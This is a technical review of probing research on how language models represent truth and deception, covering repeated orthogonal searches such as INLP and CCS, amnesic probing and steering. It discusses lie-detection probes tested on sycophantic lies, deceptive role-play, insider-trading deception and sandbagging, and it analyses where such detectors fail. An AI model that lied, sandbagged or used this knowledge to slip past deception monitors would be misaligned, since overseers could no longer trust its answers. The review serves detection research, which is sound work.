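In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran repeated searches on language models with up to 70 billion parameters. These searches used labels in every round, so they are versions of INLP rather than Recursive CCS. They can show that information about truth or lying remains after earlier removals, but not whether a search without labels would keep finding truth in a newer model.

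### Up to a hundred directions for wrong arguments

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) ran the longest of these searches in *Caught in the Act*. They took questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and reduced each to one right and one wrong option. A language model then wrote a short, persuasive argument for one of the two. The researchers trained a logistic regression probe on the activations at the end of the argument to detect whether the model had argued for the wrong option. They call arguments for the wrong option deceptive, but acknowledge that asking a model to write them may not produce true deception.

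Boxo and colleagues tested four Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Probes on the smallest models were close to chance from the start, while probes on the larger models reached about 80% accuracy in Qwen 7B and 14B and 90% in DeepSeek 7B. Under INLP, accuracy fell to chance after about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B, but only after nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B. The researchers suspect that more capable models will show still more directions.

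These counts may reflect the experiment as much as the models. The only sample size in the paper is 400 arguments per model, in a chart of how well the models followed instructions. If the probes used the same 400 arguments and trained on 320 of them, all the probes together could use at most 320 directions. This is because, with the usual penalty on large weights, a logistic regression probe's weights are a weighted sum of its training vectors. A search of 100 rounds would use up almost a third of these directions, even though Qwen 14B has 5,120 activations at each layer. A larger dataset could therefore change the count for the same model.

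The paper doesn't describe a split between training and test arguments. The accuracies suggest there was one, since a probe with thousands of weights could fit 400 training examples perfectly unless a strong penalty prevented it. But we don't know whether the test arguments also helped determine the projections. If they did, the effect Johansson found could have lowered accuracy and ended the search too early.

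The paper gives no formal stopping rule either. On 80 test arguments, a probe that is no better than chance will usually score between 39% and 61%. If accuracy falls slowly from 61% to 50%, the number of rounds depends heavily on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

Boxo and colleagues also didn't try removing the mean difference. By the equal-means theorem, removing that one direction would have kept logistic regression from finding another probe on the same data in every model, whether INLP needed 20 rounds or 100. The long searches show only that most of the probes pointed far from the mean difference, perhaps partly because a small dataset made their weights noisy.

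### INLP as a lie detector

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared INLP with ordinary logistic regression for detecting lies by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They added 1,000 examples of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations to the training data and tested the probes on four other kinds of lie.

In one test, the model tried to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it was human. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.76 at an early layer and 0.84 at a later one, while INLP had 0.74 and 0.82. Moustafa and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that the information about deception is partly spread across directions. But they don't report how many rounds of INLP they ran, so it's unclear how many removals led to the loss of 0.02.

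The other tests are harder to interpret. When the model hid a user's gender, both methods scored between 0.40 and 0.56, so there was little information for a removal to destroy. When the model denied knowing how to do something dangerous, both scored between 0.13 and 0.15 because the probes usually ranked lies as more honest than honest answers. INLP left this reversed ranking almost unchanged, so some information survived the removals, but a probe that relied on it would have been wrong most of the time.

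### Which directions work in every domain?

Ying and colleagues used INLP to find out whether later directions carry the same information as earlier ones. They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- logical, such as the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
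- ethical, such as whether it is wrong to tell a jury the correct information

The ethical set had 4,000 examples and the others about 1,200 each.

For sycophantic lies, the researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions without any context, then asked them again on behalf of an invented expert who suggested an answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the expert's, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the matching honest case, the same expert suggested the model's original answer. Llama-3.3-70B switched on 8.5% of the questions.

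In another dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. They also used existing tests in which models lie about insider trading, play deceptive roles or hide their abilities.

Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on the dishonest-person data. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. This probe must use information about the prompt's instructions as well as literal truth, because a probe that detected only literal truth would rank the dishonest-person statements backwards.

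The repeated search had two stages. In the first, the researchers trained each probe on all the domains together and removed its direction before training the next. They extracted five directions this way, then more from smaller groups of domains. In the second stage, they ran INLP on each domain separately and extracted four directions from each.

The first joint direction had accuracies ranging from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. The next four were also accurate in all domains. Most second-stage directions were highly accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere.

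Twenty copies of one signal would give a different result. Suppose a model has three activations that each show whether a statement is true in any domain. If the first is removed, a probe trained on definitions can use the other two, and it will also work on fiction. Now suppose instead that the second activation shows truth only for definitions and the third only for fiction. If the first is removed, a probe trained on definitions is still perfect on definitions but right only half the time on fiction. Accuracy on definitions is the same in both cases, so only a test on another domain can distinguish them.

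The low accuracy elsewhere is partly due to the method, since the first stage is designed to remove whatever several domains share. The high accuracy that remained in each domain suggests that each has some information of its own, although a domain's four directions may be copies of one another. The five joint directions may also be copies of one another. Wherever two of them are more than 84% accurate, their scores are probably positively correlated.

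The paper is inconsistent about how many shared directions the researchers removed before the second stage. The counts in the main text add up to 14, while the figures and their captions give 4, 21 and 22. The number matters because any shared information left behind would help a second-stage probe work in other domains. Some of the domain-specific directions may also reflect a dataset's wording instead of truth. A language model wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues warn that this may have introduced such wording patterns.

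A separate experiment came close to the control that Boxo and colleagues did not run. It used LEACE to equalize the average representations of true and false statements for one kind of truth at a time. This single removal ended the search for that kind, since probes trained on it then did no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.5). Probes trained on the other kinds remained almost perfect on their own data.

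The remaining probes transferred to some domains but not others. To explain this pattern, the researchers fitted a statistical model in which any group of domains could share directions, with a penalty on the total number of directions. The fit assigned most of the capacity to groups of three to six domains. Because of the penalty, the fit is an economical description of the results, not a count of the directions in the language model.

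How much the domains share also depends on the model's training. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant.

The table compares the repeated searches with Roger's original experiment.

| Study | Model | Labels used in the search? | Rounds | Accuracy at the end | Effect of one well-chosen removal |
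|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roger | UnifiedQA, GPT-J | No, only to choose the sign | 20 | Slightly below the first round (92% in UnifiedQA) | Accuracy fell to about 50% |
| Boxo and colleagues | Qwen 3B to 14B, DeepSeek 7B | Yes | About 20 to nearly 100 | About chance | Not tested |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Yes | Not reported | AUROC of 0.74 and 0.82 on the best test set | Not tested |
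| Ying and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 5 on all domains, more on groups, then 4 per domain | High in all domains for the first 5, and mostly only at home for the last 4 | AUROC fell to about 0.5 in the chosen domain only |

### The plane shared by truth and negation

Researchers know what separate truth directions represent in at least one case. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler showed in 2024 that a model's activations represent truth in a plane spanned by two directions. True statements score higher than false ones along the general truth direction, whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity direction, true statements score higher than false ones when the statements are affirmative and lower when they are negated.

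The table gives an example with made-up positions on the plane.

| Statement | Truth value | General | Polarity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | True | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Paris is in Spain. | False | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain. | True | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | False | −2 | 3 | 1 |

A probe that adds the two numbers gets both affirmative sentences right and both negated ones wrong. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* found almost this pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction computed from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements. The mean differences for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415, close to the −0.38 in this example.

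The two directions classify every affirmative statement the same way, as with Schouten and Bloem's statements about cities, so a repeated search on affirmative statements could return either direction or both. They classify every negated statement in opposite ways.

The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth at layer 7, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane is probably a stage in the model's processing.

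Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", to true and false statements. They trained separate probes for true, false and neither on 16 models. They found that the models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically and have a distinct signal for statements that are neither, so truth and falsehood may not be opposite ends of one line. Searching with only true and false labels does not train a probe to separate the third group.

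### Counting dimensions without a removal loop

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* also measured how much a single direction misses. For 14 small models, it took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and found the direction along which their activations differ most. This method needs labels only to choose the direction's sign. The paper then compared this direction with a probe trained on labels.

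In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of well-known facts, compared with 0.989 for the trained probe. On a mixture of two harder datasets, the direction had an AUROC of 0.638 and the probe 0.841. The paper interprets the gap as a measure of how many dimensions truth occupies, and argues that models use fewer dimensions for facts they know.

But a trained linear probe also uses only one direction. It may do better because it can give less weight to noisy activations, as the best classifier did in the earlier example with two activations. Adding the direction with the second-largest difference raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC only from 0.792 to 0.795 on CounterFact, a set of factual statements. So the gap may show only that the direction with the largest difference isn't the best classifier, not how many directions carry information about truth.

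The link between the gap and knowledge is also inconsistent. The paper estimates knowledge by how often a model completes a fact correctly, and finds that the gap generally shrinks as this rate rises within a family of models. In the two Granite models, however, the rate rises from 26% to 34% while the gap grows slightly, from 0.144 to 0.150. The chat version of Gemma-2-2b completes slightly fewer facts correctly than the base version but has a much smaller gap, 0.007 compared with 0.098.

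The average gap in six models was 0.094 when each sentence ended with a full stop, but only 0.016 when it didn't. The gap was smaller without the full stop because the last token was then the answer word itself, so the search could use the difference between the two answer words.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) counted how many principal components a probe needs to work on a new kind of deception. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on two insider-trading datasets and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Using all the activations, the probes had AUROCs of 0.706 and 0.874 on the insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging.

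The researchers then chose components one at a time from the 100 with the most variance, using labels from the new dataset to see which helped. On average, 8 to 15 components were enough. The AUROC rose to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the results of probes trained directly on those datasets. Taking the same number of components in order of variance did much worse on both.

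These 8 to 15 components form a single probe rather than separate truth directions. Leaving out the other components stops the probe from relying on features that work only in the role-playing data. Many probes can do equally well on the training data, but Yoo and Skapars needed labels from the new data to find the components that transferred best. They also had a language model pick components from descriptions of what each seemed to represent. This required no labels from the new datasets and raised the AUROC to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only to 0.662 on sandbagging.

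*From Directions to Cones* (2025) instead looked for directions that change a model's answers. It found sets of several directions whose positive combinations reliably change its answers about true-or-false statements, but it didn't find a meaning for the individual directions.

### Do different tasks use different directions?

Orthogonal probes from one dataset often give nearly the same answers. The angle between probes from different tasks is just as poor a guide to how similarly they behave, so it is better to test each probe on the other's task.

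*Correctness Is a Direction* computed a mean-difference direction between right and wrong answers for each of three datasets, the ARC-Challenge science questions, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA. In five models, no two of these directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most cosines were below 0.17 in magnitude. The paper concludes that the models represent different kinds of correctness in nearly independent subspaces.

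The transfer results for the two sets of science questions don't fit that conclusion well. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the cosine between the ARC and biology directions was below 0.16 in magnitude. Yet using the ARC direction to answer biology questions was 20.4 percentage points more accurate than choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. The direction computed from biology questions gave no improvement. The MMLU directions were computed from only 10 to 30 labeled examples per subject, so the biology direction was probably noisy. Noise spread over hundreds of dimensions would lower its cosine with the ARC direction even if the model represented correctness the same way for both sets of questions.

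There is better evidence that TruthfulQA is different. In the three smallest models, the ARC direction improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 percentage points, while a direction computed from TruthfulQA examples improved it by 38 to 45. The second direction must use information that the first lacks, but that information could be about how TruthfulQA's right and wrong answers are written.

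## Does the model use the directions that are removed?

An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses that information to answer questions. Suppose two activations are both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the model's answers depend only on the first. A probe could read either one with perfect accuracy, but setting the second to zero wouldn't change the answers. To find out which activation the model uses, a researcher has to change each one separately and check whether the answers change.

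Probes can often detect information that the model's answers don't express. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) found that probes on LLaMA-7B were about 40 percentage points more accurate on TruthfulQA than the model's written answers. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit correctly to an ally and wrongly to a rival. The model lied to the rival in every test, but a probe trained on both situations still identified the true bit perfectly at the last layer. The prompt stated the bit, so the probe may only have detected a leftover copy of it.

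### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether models use the information that probes find. It removes a property from the activations with INLP, lets the model finish its computation, and compares the new predictions with the original ones. If the model relied on the property, its predictions should get worse.

They applied this to BERT, which predicts words from 768 activations at its last layer. They removed six properties of each word, including its part of speech and whether it begins or ends a phrase. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and it predicted that word correctly 94% of the time.

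Any large change to the activations might hurt the predictions, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. If accuracy falls just as much, the experiment gives no evidence that the model used the property. The second restores the property by attaching a short vector that encodes the word's correct class and retraining the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop.

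| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (most common class) | Word prediction after removal | After random removal | After restoring the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
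| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use at this point. A probe detected them well, but removing them made the model's predictions very slightly better. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing the property hurt predictions was close to zero (0.085 in magnitude). Elazar and colleagues concluded that high probe accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the information.

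The correlation is weaker evidence than the phrase boundaries. With six properties, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Accuracy is also always lower when more directions are removed. Subtracting the damage done by random removal raises the correlation with probe accuracy to about 0.6, which could still be due to chance.

The kinds of mistakes BERT made are better evidence that it used part of speech, because general damage would be unlikely to produce them. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing the broad part of speech lowered its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. It also began to put content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" for "and".

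A property's importance can also depend on the layer. For hidden words, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers hurt the predictions more than removing them at the end. Later layers can also recover removed information. When BERT could see the word and the researchers removed its part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. So if a removal doesn't change the output, the model may still have used the information after recovering it in a later layer.

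### How much of the damage is a side effect?

Removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions destroyed more than the grammatical relations, since restoring those relations brought accuracy back only to 73.8%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says the main weakness of amnesic probing is that the change in behavior is hard to interpret if the removal is incomplete or affects other concepts.

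Haghighatkhah and colleagues measured these side effects in the gender experiment with word vectors by checking the three nearest neighbors of 40 random words. INLP changed 43 of the 120 neighbors, while a single projection along the mean difference changed 8.

They then added 34 random projections to the single mean projection. This raised average agreement with human judgments of word similarity from 0.385 to 0.478, almost as high as with INLP. The random projections also reproduced most of INLP's apparent reduction in gender stereotypes. One test measured whether stereotyped words lie closer to male or female names. Its score was 0.173 after the mean projection and 0.008 after INLP, and adding the random projections lowered it to about INLP's level. Most of INLP's effect after its first few rounds therefore came from removing dimensions, regardless of which ones.

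Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT with mean projection and LEACE, which remove far fewer directions than INLP. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words after each removal, then after removing the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% with nothing removed.

| Property removed | INLP / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
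| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. Under the method's rules, this would mean there is no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. With mean projection and LEACE, random removal did almost nothing, and targeted removal did clear damage for every property. The estimated importance of each property was also lower than with INLP. Removing grammatical relations caused a drop of 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

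The INLP controls probably failed more because of their design than because of how BERT works. In the version with hidden words, removing 738 INLP directions reduced the number of independent dimensions in the test data by only 425, so many of the directions must have overlapped. Random directions hardly overlap until they fill the space, and the 779 removed as a control for grammatical relations in the main version are enough to erase all 768 dimensions. The random control therefore removed more independent dimensions than the INLP removal it was supposed to match. A fairer control would remove the same number.

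A smaller drop can also be inaccurate. Mean projection and LEACE equalize the class averages, which can leave information that a nonlinear part of the model could use. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2025) compared the leading methods and found that they all trade off completeness (removing all of the target property) against selectivity (leaving everything else unchanged). INLP's drop probably overstates how much BERT uses a property, and LEACE's may understate it.

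### Why an accurate probe can point in an inert direction

A probe can also read information that the model uses and still point in a direction that has no effect. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens in linear regression. Express the activations in terms of their principal components, which are uncorrelated. The probe's weight on each component is then

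w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the component's covariance with the target in the training data, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, a component that barely varies can get a huge weight from a tiny accidental covariance.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 examples and a target with variance 1. One component has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, so its weight is 0.5. Another has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is unrelated to the target, but sampling noise typically gives it a covariance of about 0.0001, so its weight is 0.0001/0.0001 = 1. The probe's scores still come almost entirely from the useful component, because the other hardly varies. But projecting out the probe's direction would remove only 20% of the useful component. With a penalty of λ/n = 0.01, the weights become 0.495 and 0.01, and the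 direction is almost entirely the useful one.

Emneby and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-7B uses the direction found by a probe for the birth years of famous people. They took the activations for one person, replaced their component along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. With an unpenalized probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no change. With a penalty chosen to maximize the effect, it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction trained directly to change the output. The unpenalized probe had the lowest error at reading birth years, but this was measured on the same 8,000 examples used to train it.

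With a very large penalty, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which for true and false statements means they point along the mean difference. This fits with *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which found that mean-difference probes identify truth directions better than other linear probes. In the birth-year experiment, though, the effect on the model grew with the penalty only up to a point and then declined, so the mean difference isn't always the best choice.

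If some of Roger's twenty directions consist mostly of components that barely vary, removing those directions would have little effect on the model's answers, even if the model used the same information as the probes.

### Removing and adding truth directions

There is direct evidence that at least one truth direction affects a model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and asked it whether statements were true or false. Projecting out the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues at layer 20 changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements. That direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

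To find out which part of the direction was responsible, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of features from a dictionary, which here had 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

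| What was removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features contributing most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The features most aligned with the probe had little effect on the answers, partly because alignment doesn't measure how strongly a feature is active. Choosing features by activity as well as alignment nearly tripled the effect. For much the same reason, the ordinary cosine is a poor measure of whether two probes agree.

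The model didn't become more honest when Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 shared features and tested it on 800 statements. The removal changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing the features took away evidence for "true" whether or not "true" was correct.

Removing a direction tests whether the model normally relies on it, while adding more of it, called steering, tests whether later layers respond to it. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along the directions from their two-stage search, using 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers before and after shifting the output of layer 15 along one direction.

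Steering with directions specific to one domain raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05. Steering with the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, multiplying the ratio by about 0.93. Both effects were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model already strongly preferred the correct answer. Steering had very little effect when the model preferred the wrong answer.

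The general direction was found in the stage of the search that looks for probes accurate in every domain, so broad accuracy was a poor guide to usefulness for steering. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of the specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. The mixture would include the sycophancy direction, and steering along that direction lowered the preference for correct answers even more. However, the effects are small, and the main results don't compare them with random directions, so the average change of 0.05 might be close to what an arbitrary shift of the same size would produce.

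### Hundreds of vectors that make a model write code

Repeated orthogonal searches can also find steering vectors. A 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, which has 2,048 activations per layer, began with a vector of length 7 that made the model reply in Python when added at layer 8. The search then repeatedly looked for a new vector, orthogonal to all the earlier ones, that produced activations at layer 16 similar to those the first vector produced. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python. Later vectors mostly produced refusals or answers to requests that the model would normally refuse.

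The new vectors needed a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, and those tested stopped working when scaled down to 7. One proposed explanation is that a single direction makes the model write code, and each vector contains a small amount of it. The rest of each vector would be directions that have little effect. A separate test on GPT-2 supports the idea that many such directions exist, since random vectors changed its output much less than random vectors that matched the normal variation in its activations.

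This explanation is arithmetically possible. The squared cosines between one direction and a set of orthogonal vectors can't add up to more than 1, so 800 such vectors can't all have cosines above 1/√800, or about 0.035. A vector of length 20 with that cosine has a component of 0.7 along the effective direction. The original vector, with length 7, would need a cosine of only 0.1 to have the same component.

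But if a component of 0.7 were enough on its own, about one in twenty random vectors of length 20 should also make the model write code, because a random vector in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.022 with a given direction. Researchers could easily check this by adding such vectors to the model.

Averaging the vectors gives mixed evidence. With the average of the first 20, the model refused instead of writing code. An average of 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 has a length of only about 4.5, and scaling the averages back up made the model write code again. That shows the vectors have something in common. But averaging doesn't reduce a component that all the vectors share, so if only that component mattered, the average should have worked without rescaling. The overall length must matter too, possibly because the model normalizes its activations before each layer's computations,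 so adding a long vector shrinks everything else.

The model may instead store common features such as "write code" many times, or each vector may make the model likely to produce a particular word that usually appears in code. The experimenter doubted that a model would need 800 copies of one feature. Separate word features could explain the number of vectors, but they give no reason to expect that a rescaled average would also work.

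So even if steering worked along each of twenty orthogonal truth-probe directions, that wouldn't show that the model has twenty separate mechanisms. The steering vectors could all work through one shared direction, especially if they had to be unusually long to have any effect.

### The missing test on Recursive CCS

No one appears to have tested whether a model uses the successive directions found by Recursive CCS. Roger's post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reports the probes' accuracy but not how removing their directions affects the model's answers. The closest work is by Li and colleagues, who cited Roger and trained a second truth probe orthogonal to the first. The second probe also beat chance, but they used it to plot the activations. Their steering experiments included a single CCS direction as a baseline. They wrote that it was unclear whether CCS directions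 cause the model's processing of truth or only correlate with it.

An amnesic test of the twenty directions should have much smaller side effects than most INLP experiments, because the directions take up only about 2% of UnifiedQA's dimensions. In BERT, removing 36 random directions out of 768, or about 5%, lowered accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

The test would have to remove the directions together as well as one at a time. If the model uses several copies of the same information, removing any one of them may change nothing. The control should also remove random directions that account for as much variance as the CCS directions, since removing directions along which the activations barely vary would have little effect in any case.

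Position also matters because Roger's probes read the activations at the end of a text that already contains the answer. In GPT-J, changing the last layer at that point can affect only the next word, not the answer. A useful test would let the model judge the answer afterwards, for example by asking whether it was correct. It would also remove the directions from an earlier layer at every token, because otherwise the model could get the same information from unchanged activations.

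## How many candidates remain, and how many labels would choose among them?

Burns's 2022 plan for finding a model's beliefs depended on there being only a few truth-like features. Once a search had listed them, he usually imagined that choosing among them would take one to three bits of information (the answers to one to three yes-or-no questions), which is enough for two to eight features. He didn't think that needing ten bits, enough for 1,024 features, would be very different.

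Roger's twenty accurate probes seemed to refute this. Burns didn't think they did, and the disagreement depends on what counts as a separate candidate.

### Twenty directions or twenty bits?

Choosing one of twenty directions takes less than five bits, since five bits can distinguish 32 options. Roger's estimate is higher because linear combinations of good directions are often good too. Suppose each of the twenty directions gets a weight of 0 or 1, and the new probe adds up the directions with a weight of 1. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to set the weights, so specifying one takes 20 bits. Finer weights would take more bits, which is why Roger wrote "at least 20 bits".

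In his reply to the post, Burns said he mostly cared about how many "functionally different" features there are. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, as he guessed, tilting a plane within the gap between them doesn't change how any statement is classified.

Burns originally proposed finding one truth-like feature and then looking for another that was *decorrelated* with it. Roger's search required only that the directions be orthogonal, so the twenty he found don't contradict the hypothesis that there are few features.

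But on ordinary questions, what a model believes and what a human would say are nearly always the same, so the two features are strongly correlated. A search for uncorrelated features would exclude one after finding the other.

### Counting labelings instead of directions

A better way to count candidates is to run every probe on the same list of statements and compare the labels. Two probes that label every statement the same way count as one candidate. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, likewise treat two image or text classifiers as equivalent if they make the same prediction on every item in an unlabeled dataset.

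Suppose there are K distinct candidate labelings, one of which is entirely correct, and someone can supply correct labels on request. With n labels there are at most 2ⁿ patterns. Each candidate must have a different pattern to guarantee that the labels identify the correct one, so n must be at least log₂ K.

Twenty directions can produce as few as one labeling. The most they can produce, combinations included, follows from Cover's formula. CCS compares the two halves of each contrast pair, so its threshold cancels out and the twenty directions behave like a space of 20 dimensions with the threshold at zero. For 1,000 questions with no special alignment among them, the number of labelings is

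C(1000, 20) = 2 × [(999 choose 0) + (999 choose 1) + … + (999 choose 19)] ≈ 1.4 × 10⁴⁰

which is about 2¹³³. This total includes the reverse of every labeling, so it halves if we already know which end of the scale means "true". The table assumes that we do.

| What the twenty directions produce | Distinct labelings of 1,000 questions | Fewest labels that could choose one |
|---|---|---|
| All sort the questions the same way | 1 | 0 |
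| A few features, as Burns expected | 2 to 8 | 1 to 3 |
| Twenty different labelings, ignoring combinations | 20 | 5 |
| A different labeling for every sum of directions | About 1 million | 20 |
| Every labeling that Cover's formula allows | About 7 × 10³⁹ | 133 |

So the number of directions hardly limits the number of candidates. Roger's 20 bits would be right only if every sum of directions sorted the questions differently and remained plausible. The figure in the bottom row is certainly too high for accurate probes, because it includes combinations such as one probe minus another, which can cancel the signal the two share and leave mostly noise.

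The right-hand column gives the minimum number of labels, and the actual number can be higher. Suppose that twenty candidates agree on almost every statement, but nineteen of them each differ from all the others on one statement, a different one for each. If the twentieth is correct, each label rules out at most one candidate, so it takes 19 labels to choose rather than 5. Wrong labels also increase the number needed. If one label in ten is wrong, each provides at most 0.53 bits, so 20 bits would take at least 38 labels.

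### How much can accurate probes disagree?

Accuracy limits how different two labelings can be. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, compared a classifier with competitors that make slightly more errors. They proved that the two can disagree on at most

2 × (error rate of the better classifier) + (difference between the error rates)

of the items. Roger's first two joint probes on UnifiedQA had error rates of 8% and 9%, so they could disagree on at most 16% + 1% = 17% of the test questions. The reason is simple. On a yes-or-no question, two probes disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, and this can't happen more often than the two kinds of error put together.

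A larger set of probes can disagree on far more questions than any two of them do. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 points and four linear classifiers, each 75% accurate. Each is wrong about a different group of 25 points, so any two disagree on 50 points, but the four together disagree on all 100. They also found that, in real data used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, a classifier 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it about more than 17% of the people (the match with Roger's probes is a coincidence). For 44% of the people, the prediction depended on which of the nearly equally accurate classifiers was used.

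Similarly, if thirteen probes were each wrong about a different 8% of the questions, the probes could disagree on every question. The independence test suggests that Roger's probes were far from this extreme because they made mostly the same mistakes.

The bound covers only the questions used to measure accuracy. Two probes that agree on every test question can still disagree on every statement of a new kind. For example, the general truth direction and the polarity direction agree on affirmative statements but disagree on negated ones.

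### Only disputed statements help

A label can exclude a candidate only if the candidates disagree about that statement. Suppose four probes remain:

- A detects whether a statement is true.
- B detects whether most people would call it true.
- C works like A but gives the opposite verdict on statements containing "not".
- D works like B but gives the opposite verdict on statements containing "not".

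In this example, most people believe the myths that we use only a tenth of our brains and that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

| Statement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals. | True | True | True | True |
| Humans use only a tenth of their brains. | False | True | False | True |
| Cats are not fish. | True | True | False | False |
| The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon. | True | False | False | True |

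A thousand labels on statements like the first would exclude none of the four candidates. The correct label for the second statement excludes B and D, and the correct label for the third then excludes C. These two labels are enough to identify A, which matches log₂ 4 = 2.

Random labeling mostly covers statements on which the candidates agree. If two candidates disagree on 17% of the statements, it takes about six random labels on average to reach a disputed one, or 100 if they disagree on 1%. Comparing the probes' classifications identifies the disputed statements without any labels.

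Lee and colleagues tested this approach on photographs of birds. In the training set, every waterbird was shown against water and every landbird against land, so a classifier could rely on either the bird or the background. They trained two classifiers to fit these labels but make statistically independent predictions on unlabeled photographs with a mix of bird and background combinations. They then labeled the photographs on which the two disagreed most (16 by default) and kept the classifier that scored better. It was 82.4% accurate on the hardest combination of bird and background.

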